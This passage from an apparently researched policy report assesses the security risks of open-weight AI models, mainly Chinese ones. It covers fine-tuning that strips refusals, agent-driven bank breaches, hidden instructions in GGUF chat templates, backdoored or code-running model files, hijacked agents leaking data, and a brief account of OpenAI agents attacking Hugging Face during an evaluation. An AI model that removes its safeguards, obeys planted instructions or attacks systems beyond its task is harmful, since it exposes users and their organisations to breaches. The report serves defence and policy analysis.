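Deleting a signal in the weights can remove a model's refusals, but restoring missing knowledge requires training the model on the missing material, which takes data and some expertise. However, much of hacking is ordinary programming, and a developer can't remove that knowledge without ruining the product. This is probably why the score fell by less than ten points.

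These practices don't divide neatly by country. OpenAI's tests were the most thorough of the three, but they didn't change the model that people downloaded, while Moonshot deliberately gave up some of its model's ability. DeepSeek and Alibaba presented nothing similar for their 2025 releases. At least two Chinese developers have begun to take precautions against misuse, though neither has prevented the publication of a very capable hacking model.

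### The South Korean bank breaches

In the autumn of 2026, someone used Chinese and American AI products to break into South Korean banks. The breaches came to light on September 30 and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits leaked. KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

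CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (October 7, 2026) describes an attacker who used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that lets AI agents test a network for weaknesses. ARTEX needs a language model to make its decisions, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 as the underlying models.

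The evidence about the tools is good. CrowdStrike found configuration files and records of past sessions in folders the attacker had left open on a server. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that the targets in those records overlapped with the banks in the news, which allowed a high-confidence link to the breaches.

CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it names no known group, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). It based this assessment on Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX, which anyone can download. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher educated in Guangdong, but had first entered a birth date that would make the researcher 19.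 Police haven't determined whether one person or a group was responsible, and CrowdStrike has published nothing that ties the breaches to the Chinese government.

The case doesn't clearly show that open weights helped the attacker. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to AI models rather than running it privately. If the reseller ran downloaded weights, their publication helped the attacker avoid DeepSeek's controls. If it passed the requests on to DeepSeek's own service, the attack would have worked the same way with a closed Chinese model. The attacker also used Grok and Claude Code, so closed American products didn't reliably block this attacker.

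One day before CrowdStrike's report, Nathan Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release (summarised by Blanco). The Korean breaches soon made his claim about attribution out of date, although GLM-5.3 played only a supporting role in them. A month was also too short to conclude much, since investigators often need longer to find an intrusion and work out which tools the intruder used.

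Spies have used a similar mix. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks that used ARTEX, DeepSeek and another company's commercial model against high-value targets. The security firm Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan attacks on targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and Claude Code to carry them out. But Chinese state hackers could presumably get a Chinese model even if its developer hadn't published the weights, so open publication makes more difference to attackers without a government behind them.

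### Hugging Face and the defenders

The same models also help defenders. After the summer's break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because American services wouldn't analyse some of the malicious code. Its request must have looked much like an attacker's, since both want a model to take apart working malware, and a filter that sees only the text can't easily distinguish them.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concludes from this that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection is strong where defence depends on slow institutions, such as most hospitals and, judging by the events of the autumn, some banks. Lee Eog-won, who chairs South Korea's Financial Services Commission, told parliament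 that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

Hugging Face is also unusual among victims of cyberattacks in having AI specialists and the hardware to run a large model. Its experience shows that an open model can be valuable in an emergency, but one case can't show that such models help defenders more than attackers.

An American open-weight model of the same quality would have served Hugging Face just as well, because the company needed a capable model that wouldn't refuse and that it could run itself. A closed service that had verified Hugging Face's identity in advance might also have worked. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at security work. If registration is quick enough, it could give defenders much of what they now get from open weights.

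The break-in also shows that closed models, whose weights are private, can cause serious harm without any outside attacker. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Smalley reports that Australian officials later blamed OpenAI agents for a breach of the national Medicare database, which holds data on most Australians.

### Nationality or the strongest open weights

In 2026, every open-weight model that CAISI or UK AISI identified as the best at hacking was Chinese, so Chinese developers have contributed most to this risk over the year. That doesn't mean their nationality causes the risk. If Amazon had published GLM-5.3 under its own name, people could have removed its refusals just as easily, and the South Korean attacker could have used it in the same way.

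Censorship and weaker code for Beijing's opponents could both come from political training, but nobody has suggested that such training made GLM-5.3 better at hacking. Z.ai trained it to be good at security work, for commercial reasons that an American company could share.

A developer's nationality could still affect what it publishes. Stanford's Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese lab may therefore face close scrutiny over its model's political statements but little over its hacking ability. But the American rules have a similar gap, since the White House's voluntary review of powerful models reportedly covers only closed ones. An American company that wanted to publish a model like GLM-5.3 would mainly need approval from its own lawyers and safety staff.

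American labs have so far been more cautious with their strongest models, which they sell as closed services. They do this both for safety and because a company can't charge much for a model that people can download for free. Chinese labs publish near-frontier models partly to win users abroad. The difference in risk thus comes from business strategy and from Beijing's encouragement of open releases, and either could change.

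Amazon's Ergo shows how quickly the American side can change. It is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the general index that Raschka used. Nobody has yet established that Ergo's hacking ability follows the same pattern. If it does, ending all new Chinese releases would delay the spread of hacking skills by a few months at a time, for as long as American companies kept publishing. Copies of GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation either way.

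## Downloads, hosted services and renamed copies

A downloaded model often passes through several organisations before anyone uses it, and each of them can tamper with it or make a mistake. The malicious model files that security researchers have reported came from obscure accounts rather than major Chinese or Western developers. A serious flaw also spread from Meta's code into software used to run models. Users who run a Chinese model on their own machines or through a Western cloud company normally keep their data away from the model's developer. But sellers sometimes rename a model without saying what it was, so customers may not know whose model they are using.

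### From DeepSeek's files to a finished product

DeepSeek's R1 has been through every stage of this process. DeepSeek published the weights on Hugging Face in January 2025, along with Python code that describes the model's design. DeepSeek could have trained a backdoor into the weights. Someone who stole its Hugging Face password could also have replaced the files, and users would have trusted the new ones because they came from DeepSeek's account.

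Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, describe two more attacks at the download stage. An attacker can copy a harmless model, add malicious code and upload the result as an improved version. An attacker can also alter the copy on a mirror site or in a company's local storage. The original on Hugging Face stays clean, so checking it won't reveal the change.

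Few people have the hardware to run R1's 671 billion parameters, so many use a copy that a third party has compressed or converted to another format. This can change the model's behavior by accident. Perplexity's R1-1776, for example, started refusing political questions again after compression. Someone could also tamper with a copy on purpose. Files in GGUF, a popular format for home computers, usually contain a template that formats a conversation as input for the model, and whoever makes the file could add hidden instructions to the template.

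Fine-tuning can invalidate a model's published safety tests. The House chairmen's report says that fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests refused by Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny. A company that downloaded such a copy under a new name would have no reason to suspect that most of the refusals were gone.

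Finally, a company runs the model with serving software, which handles users' requests, and builds a product around it. The company decides what the model can access. An R1 assistant that only summarises documents can give a bad summary, but one that can also send email can leak the documents if an attacker hijacks it.

### Files that can run code

Weights are numbers, but some file formats store them with instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. The most common is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding the saved object, and one of those steps can call almost any function on the computer, such as one that deletes files or opens a connection to an attacker. These steps run before the model answers any questions, so testing its answers cannot prevent the damage.

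Many files made with PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, contain pickle data. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists other ways of saving models that can let an attacker insert code, including joblib, dill, ONNX, NumPy and HDF5. Safetensors and GGUF files hold only data in a fixed layout, so loading one doesn't run code from the file. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the program that reads the file, but that is much harder than exploiting a format that runs code by design.

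Pickle is still common, including among Western developers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, covering AI models of all kinds, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these 929 included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular model among them, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. *PickleBall* (2025) found that developers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the same repository. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, so users who want the safe file may have to make sure their software doesn't load the pickle file.

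Even a model with safetensors weights can come with separate code. Developers include it when a model has a new design that standard software doesn't support yet. To load such a model with Hugging Face's Python library, the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. The library then downloads the developer's code and runs it with the same access to the computer as the user's other programs. Siddiq and colleagues use the example of R1, whose code describes how the model is built. An attacker who controlled the file could make it steal passwords.

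Siddiq and colleagues found code of this kind in 1.74% of about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face and 4.65% of about 69,000 on Alibaba's ModelScope. They then scanned it for careless programming. One scanner found at least one weakness in 7.7% of these Hugging Face repositories and 6.7% of the ModelScope ones, while another found weaknesses in 4.6% and 15.9%, respectively. The first scanner mostly flagged minor faults, and neither result shows that anyone meant harm. The results also differ on which site is worse, so they are no reason to think that code from the Chinese site is less safe.

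### Malicious uploads

In early 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious code in two Hugging Face models that the site hadn't marked as unsafe. The code would have let an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. According to CyberScoop, Hugging Face's scanner probably missed it because the uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way. The scanner also had trouble with damaged pickle files because it checked that a file was valid before looking for malicious code. Python runs the file's instructions one at a time, so code near the start can run before Python reaches the damaged part.

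Hugging Face removed both models soon after ReversingLabs reported them. They were probably a demonstration rather than part of a real attack, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious ML models exploit Pickle serialization flaw to evade detection*. They came from accounts with names like "glockr1", which don't identify any country or known developer. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes other PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran system commands when someone loaded them.

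Scanners still make many mistakes. Qin and colleagues tried PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files from popular repositories, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in their sample unsafe, and all 21 were among these harmless files. People learn to ignore warnings that are so often wrong. PickleScan and two other scanners also couldn't examine any of the malicious files in one set, which hid their pickle data in unusual packaging. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. But they designed both the scanner and the test, so the scanner may do worse against attackers who study it.

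Avoiding Chinese developers wouldn't protect a company from these uploads, because an attacker can just as easily put malicious code in a copy of Llama. Accepting only safetensors files from the developer's official account, and refusing any code that comes with them, would stop every attack described here except a stolen account or a tampered mirror. An attacker using either of those could change only the weights, and would have to plant a backdoor in them, which is much harder than adding malicious code.

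### Flaws in serving software

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported flaws in serving software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects with roots in American universities. These programs used the ZeroMQ messaging library to pass data between their parts and unpickled the messages they received. An attacker who could send a message to one of these parts could therefore run code on the server, even if every model on it was in safetensors format.

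Oligo first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama software in 2024. It spread as programmers copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) traces the later vulnerabilities to this flaw and calls them critical.

The flaws are in the serving software, so they don't depend on which model it runs. A hospital that chose Llama over Qwen for security but ran it on an old version of vLLM could have been at more risk than one that ran Qwen on an updated server. Serving software needs regular updates, and self-hosting makes the user responsible for them. A cloud company may handle them better than a small business with no security staff.

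### Three ways to run the same weights

The same DeepSeek model can expose its user to very different risks depending on who runs it.

| | DeepSeek's own app or interface | Western cloud company | Self-hosting without internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | DeepSeek and its suppliers | The cloud company | The user's organisation |
| Who can change the model | DeepSeek, at any time | The cloud company | The user's organisation |
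| What the model can reach | Anything the user uploads or connects to it | Anything the customer connects to it | Only the internal systems connected to it |

When people use DeepSeek's own service, Chinese authorities can legally demand their data from the company. A phone app adds another risk because it can collect information about the phone, which the model doesn't need.

When a Western cloud company hosts a DeepSeek model, prompts don't go to DeepSeek, but the customer has to trust the cloud company instead. Airbnb runs its Qwen models this way. According to IANS, the House committees accept that hosting a model on American servers makes user data much less likely to go directly to China. But some resellers pass requests on to the developer, so a customer who buys through one should ask who runs the model.

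Self-hosting without internet access gives the most protection, because a hijacked agent can't send data out. It could still delete files on the internal network or write insecure code that goes into a product. But many companies connect their self-hosted agents to the internet to search the web or read email. Their prompts still don't go to DeepSeek, but attackers gain a way to plant instructions and receive stolen data.

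Critics of DeepSeek often cite its security failures in early 2025, all of which were in its service. In January, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. In February, the mobile security company NowSecure found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some registration and device data without encryption. In April, South Korea's privacy regulator said that DeepSeek had transferred users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in Beijing without their consent.

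These are good reasons not to give DeepSeek's app confidential information, but they have almost no bearing on the weights. A hospital that ran R1 on its own machines in January 2025 would have had no patient records in the exposed database, and closing the database did not make R1 harder to jailbreak. Western services have had leaks too. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Chinese service also raises the question of what the state can demand, which careful engineering can't resolve.

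### How Cursor's customers learned about Kimi

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own advanced coding model without mentioning that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed the requests, which contained an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake, VentureBeat reports.

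Customers learned this only because Cursor had been careless. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon did the same for Composer 2. If it had given the model a different internal name, Fynn's method would have revealed nothing.

Moonshot said Cursor had permission to use the model through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a model hosting company, although VentureBeat questions whether Cursor had met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi. Nothing in the episode suggests that Moonshot received customers' code. The harm was that customers with rules about Chinese technology couldn't apply them, and nobody outside Cursor could check whether known problems with Kimi affected Composer.

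Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5 as the base model. It says Cursor chose the base model based on its efficiency and on tests of how well it knew coding, predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of a program's state. Cursor then trained it further on a large amount of code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good solutions. A Cursor vice-president said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing power used for Composer 2.

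Because of this extra training, even a customer who knows about the Kimi base can't rely on tests of Kimi alone. Booz Allen found that Kimi K2.5 wrote equally secure code whether or not the prompt named a US government customer. This is mildly reassuring about Composer 2, but Cursor's training could have weakened or improved that behaviour, so someone would have to test Composer itself.

Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It has since told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has made no decision and set no timetable, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, so the decision may now depend partly on SpaceX.

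Merged models are even harder to trace. Hobbyists often make them, for instance by averaging the weights of two models with the same design. Each of those parent models may itself be a merger. If one uploader leaves out a parent, everyone who builds on the merged model inherits an incomplete record. Companies' financial records don't help much either. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, paid Chinese developers nothing, so they had no purchases to record.

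### Hashes, signatures, inventories and ancestry tests

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash, so a buyer can compare the hash of a downloaded file with the one the developer published. This check detects damaged downloads and files altered on a mirror site. It doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the developer's account, because the attacker can publish a new hash along with the new file.

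A digital signature can prevent this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the developer keeps the secret key away from its Hugging Face account, a thief who steals the account password can't sign altered files. But a signature only shows who approved a file, so a dishonest developer could sign a backdoored model. Compressing a model changes its hash, so whoever compresses it has to sign the new file and record which original it came from, or users can't trace it back to the developer.

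According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen recommend a standard for recording models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", which would list a product's components. For Composer 2, a useful list would name Kimi K2.5 and the exact version, describe the training Cursor added, and name the serving software. If someone then found a flaw in that version of Kimi, Cursor's customers could tell at once that they might be affected. But the list's accuracy would depend on the company's honesty. Cursor knew it had built on Kimi and still left it out of its launch announcement, so voluntary lists would probably miss some of the cases that matter most.

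Ancestry tests could catch some false inventories. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, while two models trained separately from random starting points have largely unrelated weights. An investigator with both sets of files can therefore often tell whether one model came from the other. Gradient Flow reports that HiddenLayer also found architectural signatures in R1 that could help companies detect it in their systems. A similar structure is weaker evidence than similar weights, because another developer can copy a published design and train a model from scratch.

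Customers of a closed product such as Composer 2 can't run these tests because they never receive the weights. They can only compare its answers with those of suspected base models, and this comparison gets less reliable the more the seller has retrained the model. A regulator or a large customer could insist that the seller give an independent laboratory access to the weights.

Comparing weights can also miss distillation. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers, and the resulting model shares R1's political biases in code, but a weight comparison would identify it only as a Llama. A buyer who wanted to avoid those biases would need to know which model supplied the training answers, and at present only the developer's records can reliably show that.

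## What the Chinese state could do through its AI companies

The Chinese government could make an AI company hand over foreign users' data, stop publishing new models, or hide a backdoor in a model before releasing it. Only a backdoor would affect copies that people already run on their own machines, and there is no public evidence that the government has ordered one. There is better evidence for the risk of relying on future releases, but that risk applies to American suppliers too. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for customers worldwide.

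Much depends on whether a customer uses the developer's own service or a downloaded copy.

| What Beijing could do | Customer of the developer's service | Owner of a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Demand users' data | Exposed | Not exposed, if the copy sends nothing to the developer |
| Order a hidden change to the model | Exposed at any time | Exposed only to changes made before the download |
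| Stop new releases or foreign access | Could lose the model altogether | Keeps the model but gets no newer one |
| Push for stricter licences or higher prices | Affected when the terms change | Affected only when upgrading |

### The National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask companies for such help.

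Experts disagree about what the law can make companies do. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, argued in Lawfare in 2017 that earlier laws mainly made companies help catch foreign spies, while this one could make them help Chinese agencies collect intelligence. In a 2018 declaration for Huawei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law doesn't let the government order a company to put backdoors in telecoms equipment. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, found this unconvincing, because a company that refused the security services couldn't count on Chinese courts to protect it. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center thinks foreign critics read too much into Article 7 and pay too little attention to the lack of checks on the Chinese state.

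If Clarke and Daum are right, quoting Article 7 proves little either way. A developer might comply with a serious demand even if the law didn't require it, and repealing the article wouldn't reassure a careful foreign buyer. A document from Sen. Rick Scott's office makes the much broader claim that the Party can draw Chinese companies with American shareholders into military work at any time, and that these companies have to hide this from people outside China.

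An intelligence agency could have a developer train a backdoor into a language model only before the model is released. After release, the developer still knows things about the downloaded copies that outsiders don't, such as which prompts get past the model's refusals. If the agency obtained a private list of jailbreaks or hijacking methods, it could use them against any company still running that version.

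Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a Chinese agency has asked an AI developer for either kind of help. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Article 7 would forbid the developer to reveal the request.

### Data on Chinese servers

A Chinese agency can get users' conversations from an AI company only if the company holds them. In a 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China called the company's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" on Americans' private data, according to CyberScoop. That risk applies when people use a Chinese company's hosted service, which Airbnb's guests don't do when they write to a Qwen model on an American server.

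The nationality of the company that runs the servers can matter more than where the servers are. For example, when a South African customer uses DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud, the prompts might never leave South Africa, but a Chinese company would still hold them.

### Future releases, licences and prices

Beijing's main leverage over companies that run their own copies of Chinese models is its ability to withhold future models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the chairmen's report for the House Homeland Security Committee. If it did, a company with a Qwen-based product would gradually fall behind competitors and have to deal with newly discovered jailbreaks itself.

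Developers can also change the licence terms for new versions. The chairmen write that some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. New terms usually can't be applied to older models. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users permanent permission to run and modify it, so stricter terms for a later Qwen would affect a company only when it upgraded.

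The chairmen see low prices and stricter licences as stages of one plan. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers survive heavy losses while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly told Smalley that Beijing is using state policy and capital to kill competition.

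The financial evidence is more mixed. Caixin's *Zhipu Acquires $53 Million Beijing Office as AI Operations Expand* (2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, doubled its revenue over a year while its net loss widened to several billion yuan, mainly because of research and development. Heavy research spending is common among young technology companies and doesn't show that Zhipu sells its services below cost. Zhipu has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so the state is not its only source of money.

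WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, traced the ownership of five Chinese AI start-ups. It found that founders, technology companies and the state had put money into all five, in different proportions. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not the only cause, and that this support may not continue. If it ended, prices could rise without anyone having planned to exploit foreign customers.

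Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that open releases help start-ups attract investment and talent. US chip controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware to run the models. Users of Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy more of its cloud services.

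These motives are compatible with a state plan to build dependence, and a foreign customer can rarely tell which one explains a low price. But the customer can control how hard it is to switch. A company that keeps its own test questions and training examples can move to another model much faster than one that has built everything around Qwen's quirks.

### Military and state ties

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, saying the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. American companies need a licence to supply Zhipu with technology covered by US export rules, but the listing doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis, according to a Reuters report by Cash. Digital Watch's *Chinese tech company Zhipu questions US trade ban* reports that the company also said it operates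 lawfully and transparently.

In an annex to their November 2026 report, the House chairmen made a new allegation that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The chairmen understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). IANS reported no reply from Zhipu to this allegation. The House report also has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

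The chairmen also found military purchasing notices that named Chinese models:

- In October 2024, the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network.
- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command information system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May, it invited comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all on an internal network without internet access.
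- On July 2, it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions.
- On July 10, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These notices are good evidence that the Chinese military wants to use the models, but weak evidence that the developers work with it. A contractor could download DeepSeek's weights and install them without telling DeepSeek. Chinese military researchers built a chatbot on Meta's Llama in the same way, and that doesn't suggest Meta helped them. The notices also describe planned purchases, and the chairmen didn't identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

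The visits to Zhipu are more worrying because they involve the company itself. If the Cyberspace Force has a regular channel to Zhipu, it could ask for a backdoor, or for details of undisclosed weaknesses in the model, more easily than an agency with no such contact. For this reason, a defence ministry could reasonably start from a higher probability that GLM has a backdoor. But the visits could also have concerned an ordinary sale or a demonstration of the model's hacking abilities, and nobody can tell from them whether the weights contain a backdoor.

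### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

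The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to how the companies got access and how much they took. The agencies say the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies that hid where the requests came from. They say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, collected the models' written reasoning as well as their answers, and spread requests across many routes so that no American company would see the whole campaign.

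The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They also write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns, since it could have known about them without having asked for them.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but all three came out after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot didn't need unauthorised access to use it. These problems are a reason to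 treat the individual entries with care, but they don't refute the main charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already made from their own records.

Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run Global Times that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. It did not address the allegations about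 proxies and shared subscriptions in its reply.

American AI companies object to distillation on commercial grounds, because they spend heavily to develop an ability and a competitor then uses their models' answers to reproduce it for less and gives the result away. The US government shares this concern and also has a strategic one, because copying shortens the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, argued that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us".

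None of this makes a model unsafe to run. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi on a million of Claude's answers to programming questions. Kimi would probably get better at programming, but the copying wouldn't plant a backdoor, open a connection to Beijing or make Kimi easier to hijack. A hospital that tested two equally capable models, one distilled and one not, would have no reason to consider the distilled one more vulnerable to these problems.

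Distillation can still affect security indirectly. It can give a downloadable model dangerous skills without the original's filters, which adds to the misuse risk for everyone. If the allegations about proxies are true, a developer is also willing to break other companies' rules, which might lower a buyer's trust in it.

The American response to distillation could create another risk. The agencies advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. If a Chinese developer trained on these altered answers without noticing, the defects could reach every company that used the resulting model, including American ones. Nobody has reported such a case, and a developer that tests its data might catch the altered answers.

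### Beijing's debate over open weights

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with some observers who took this as a promise to keep publishing weights, because Xi went on to call for "security and controllability" and ended with a warning about loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

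Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to block future releases. China already monitors its internet closely, the models come with political training, and running the best ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for the government to step in.

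Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Z.ai still published the weights after a two-week delay. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The Chinese government has therefore not stopped these releases so far, although it may have influenced the precautions the two companies took.

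China's security services have begun to voice concern about AI-assisted hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. Both are closed American products, but his warning applies at least as well to GLM-5.3, which a criminal can download and use against a Chinese power company.

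If Beijing stopped Chinese releases, a foreign company that depends on them would lose them whether the motive was fear of hackers or a desire for leverage. Fear of hackers might even be the more likely motive, because a government that wants other countries to depend on its models has a reason to keep supplying them.

### American power over American models

The United States has used its power over an AI developer more openly than China has. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as Reuters also reported in *US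 Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026).

This was a temporary export-control order, though some accounts called it a ban. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appeared to be a significant new use of that law, according to a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Both models were closed, so the order did not concern open weights.

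Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak for Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The two explanations are compatible, since fear of a jailbreak could have contributed to that worry.

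On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The Commerce Department later withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models after the company agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose them, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

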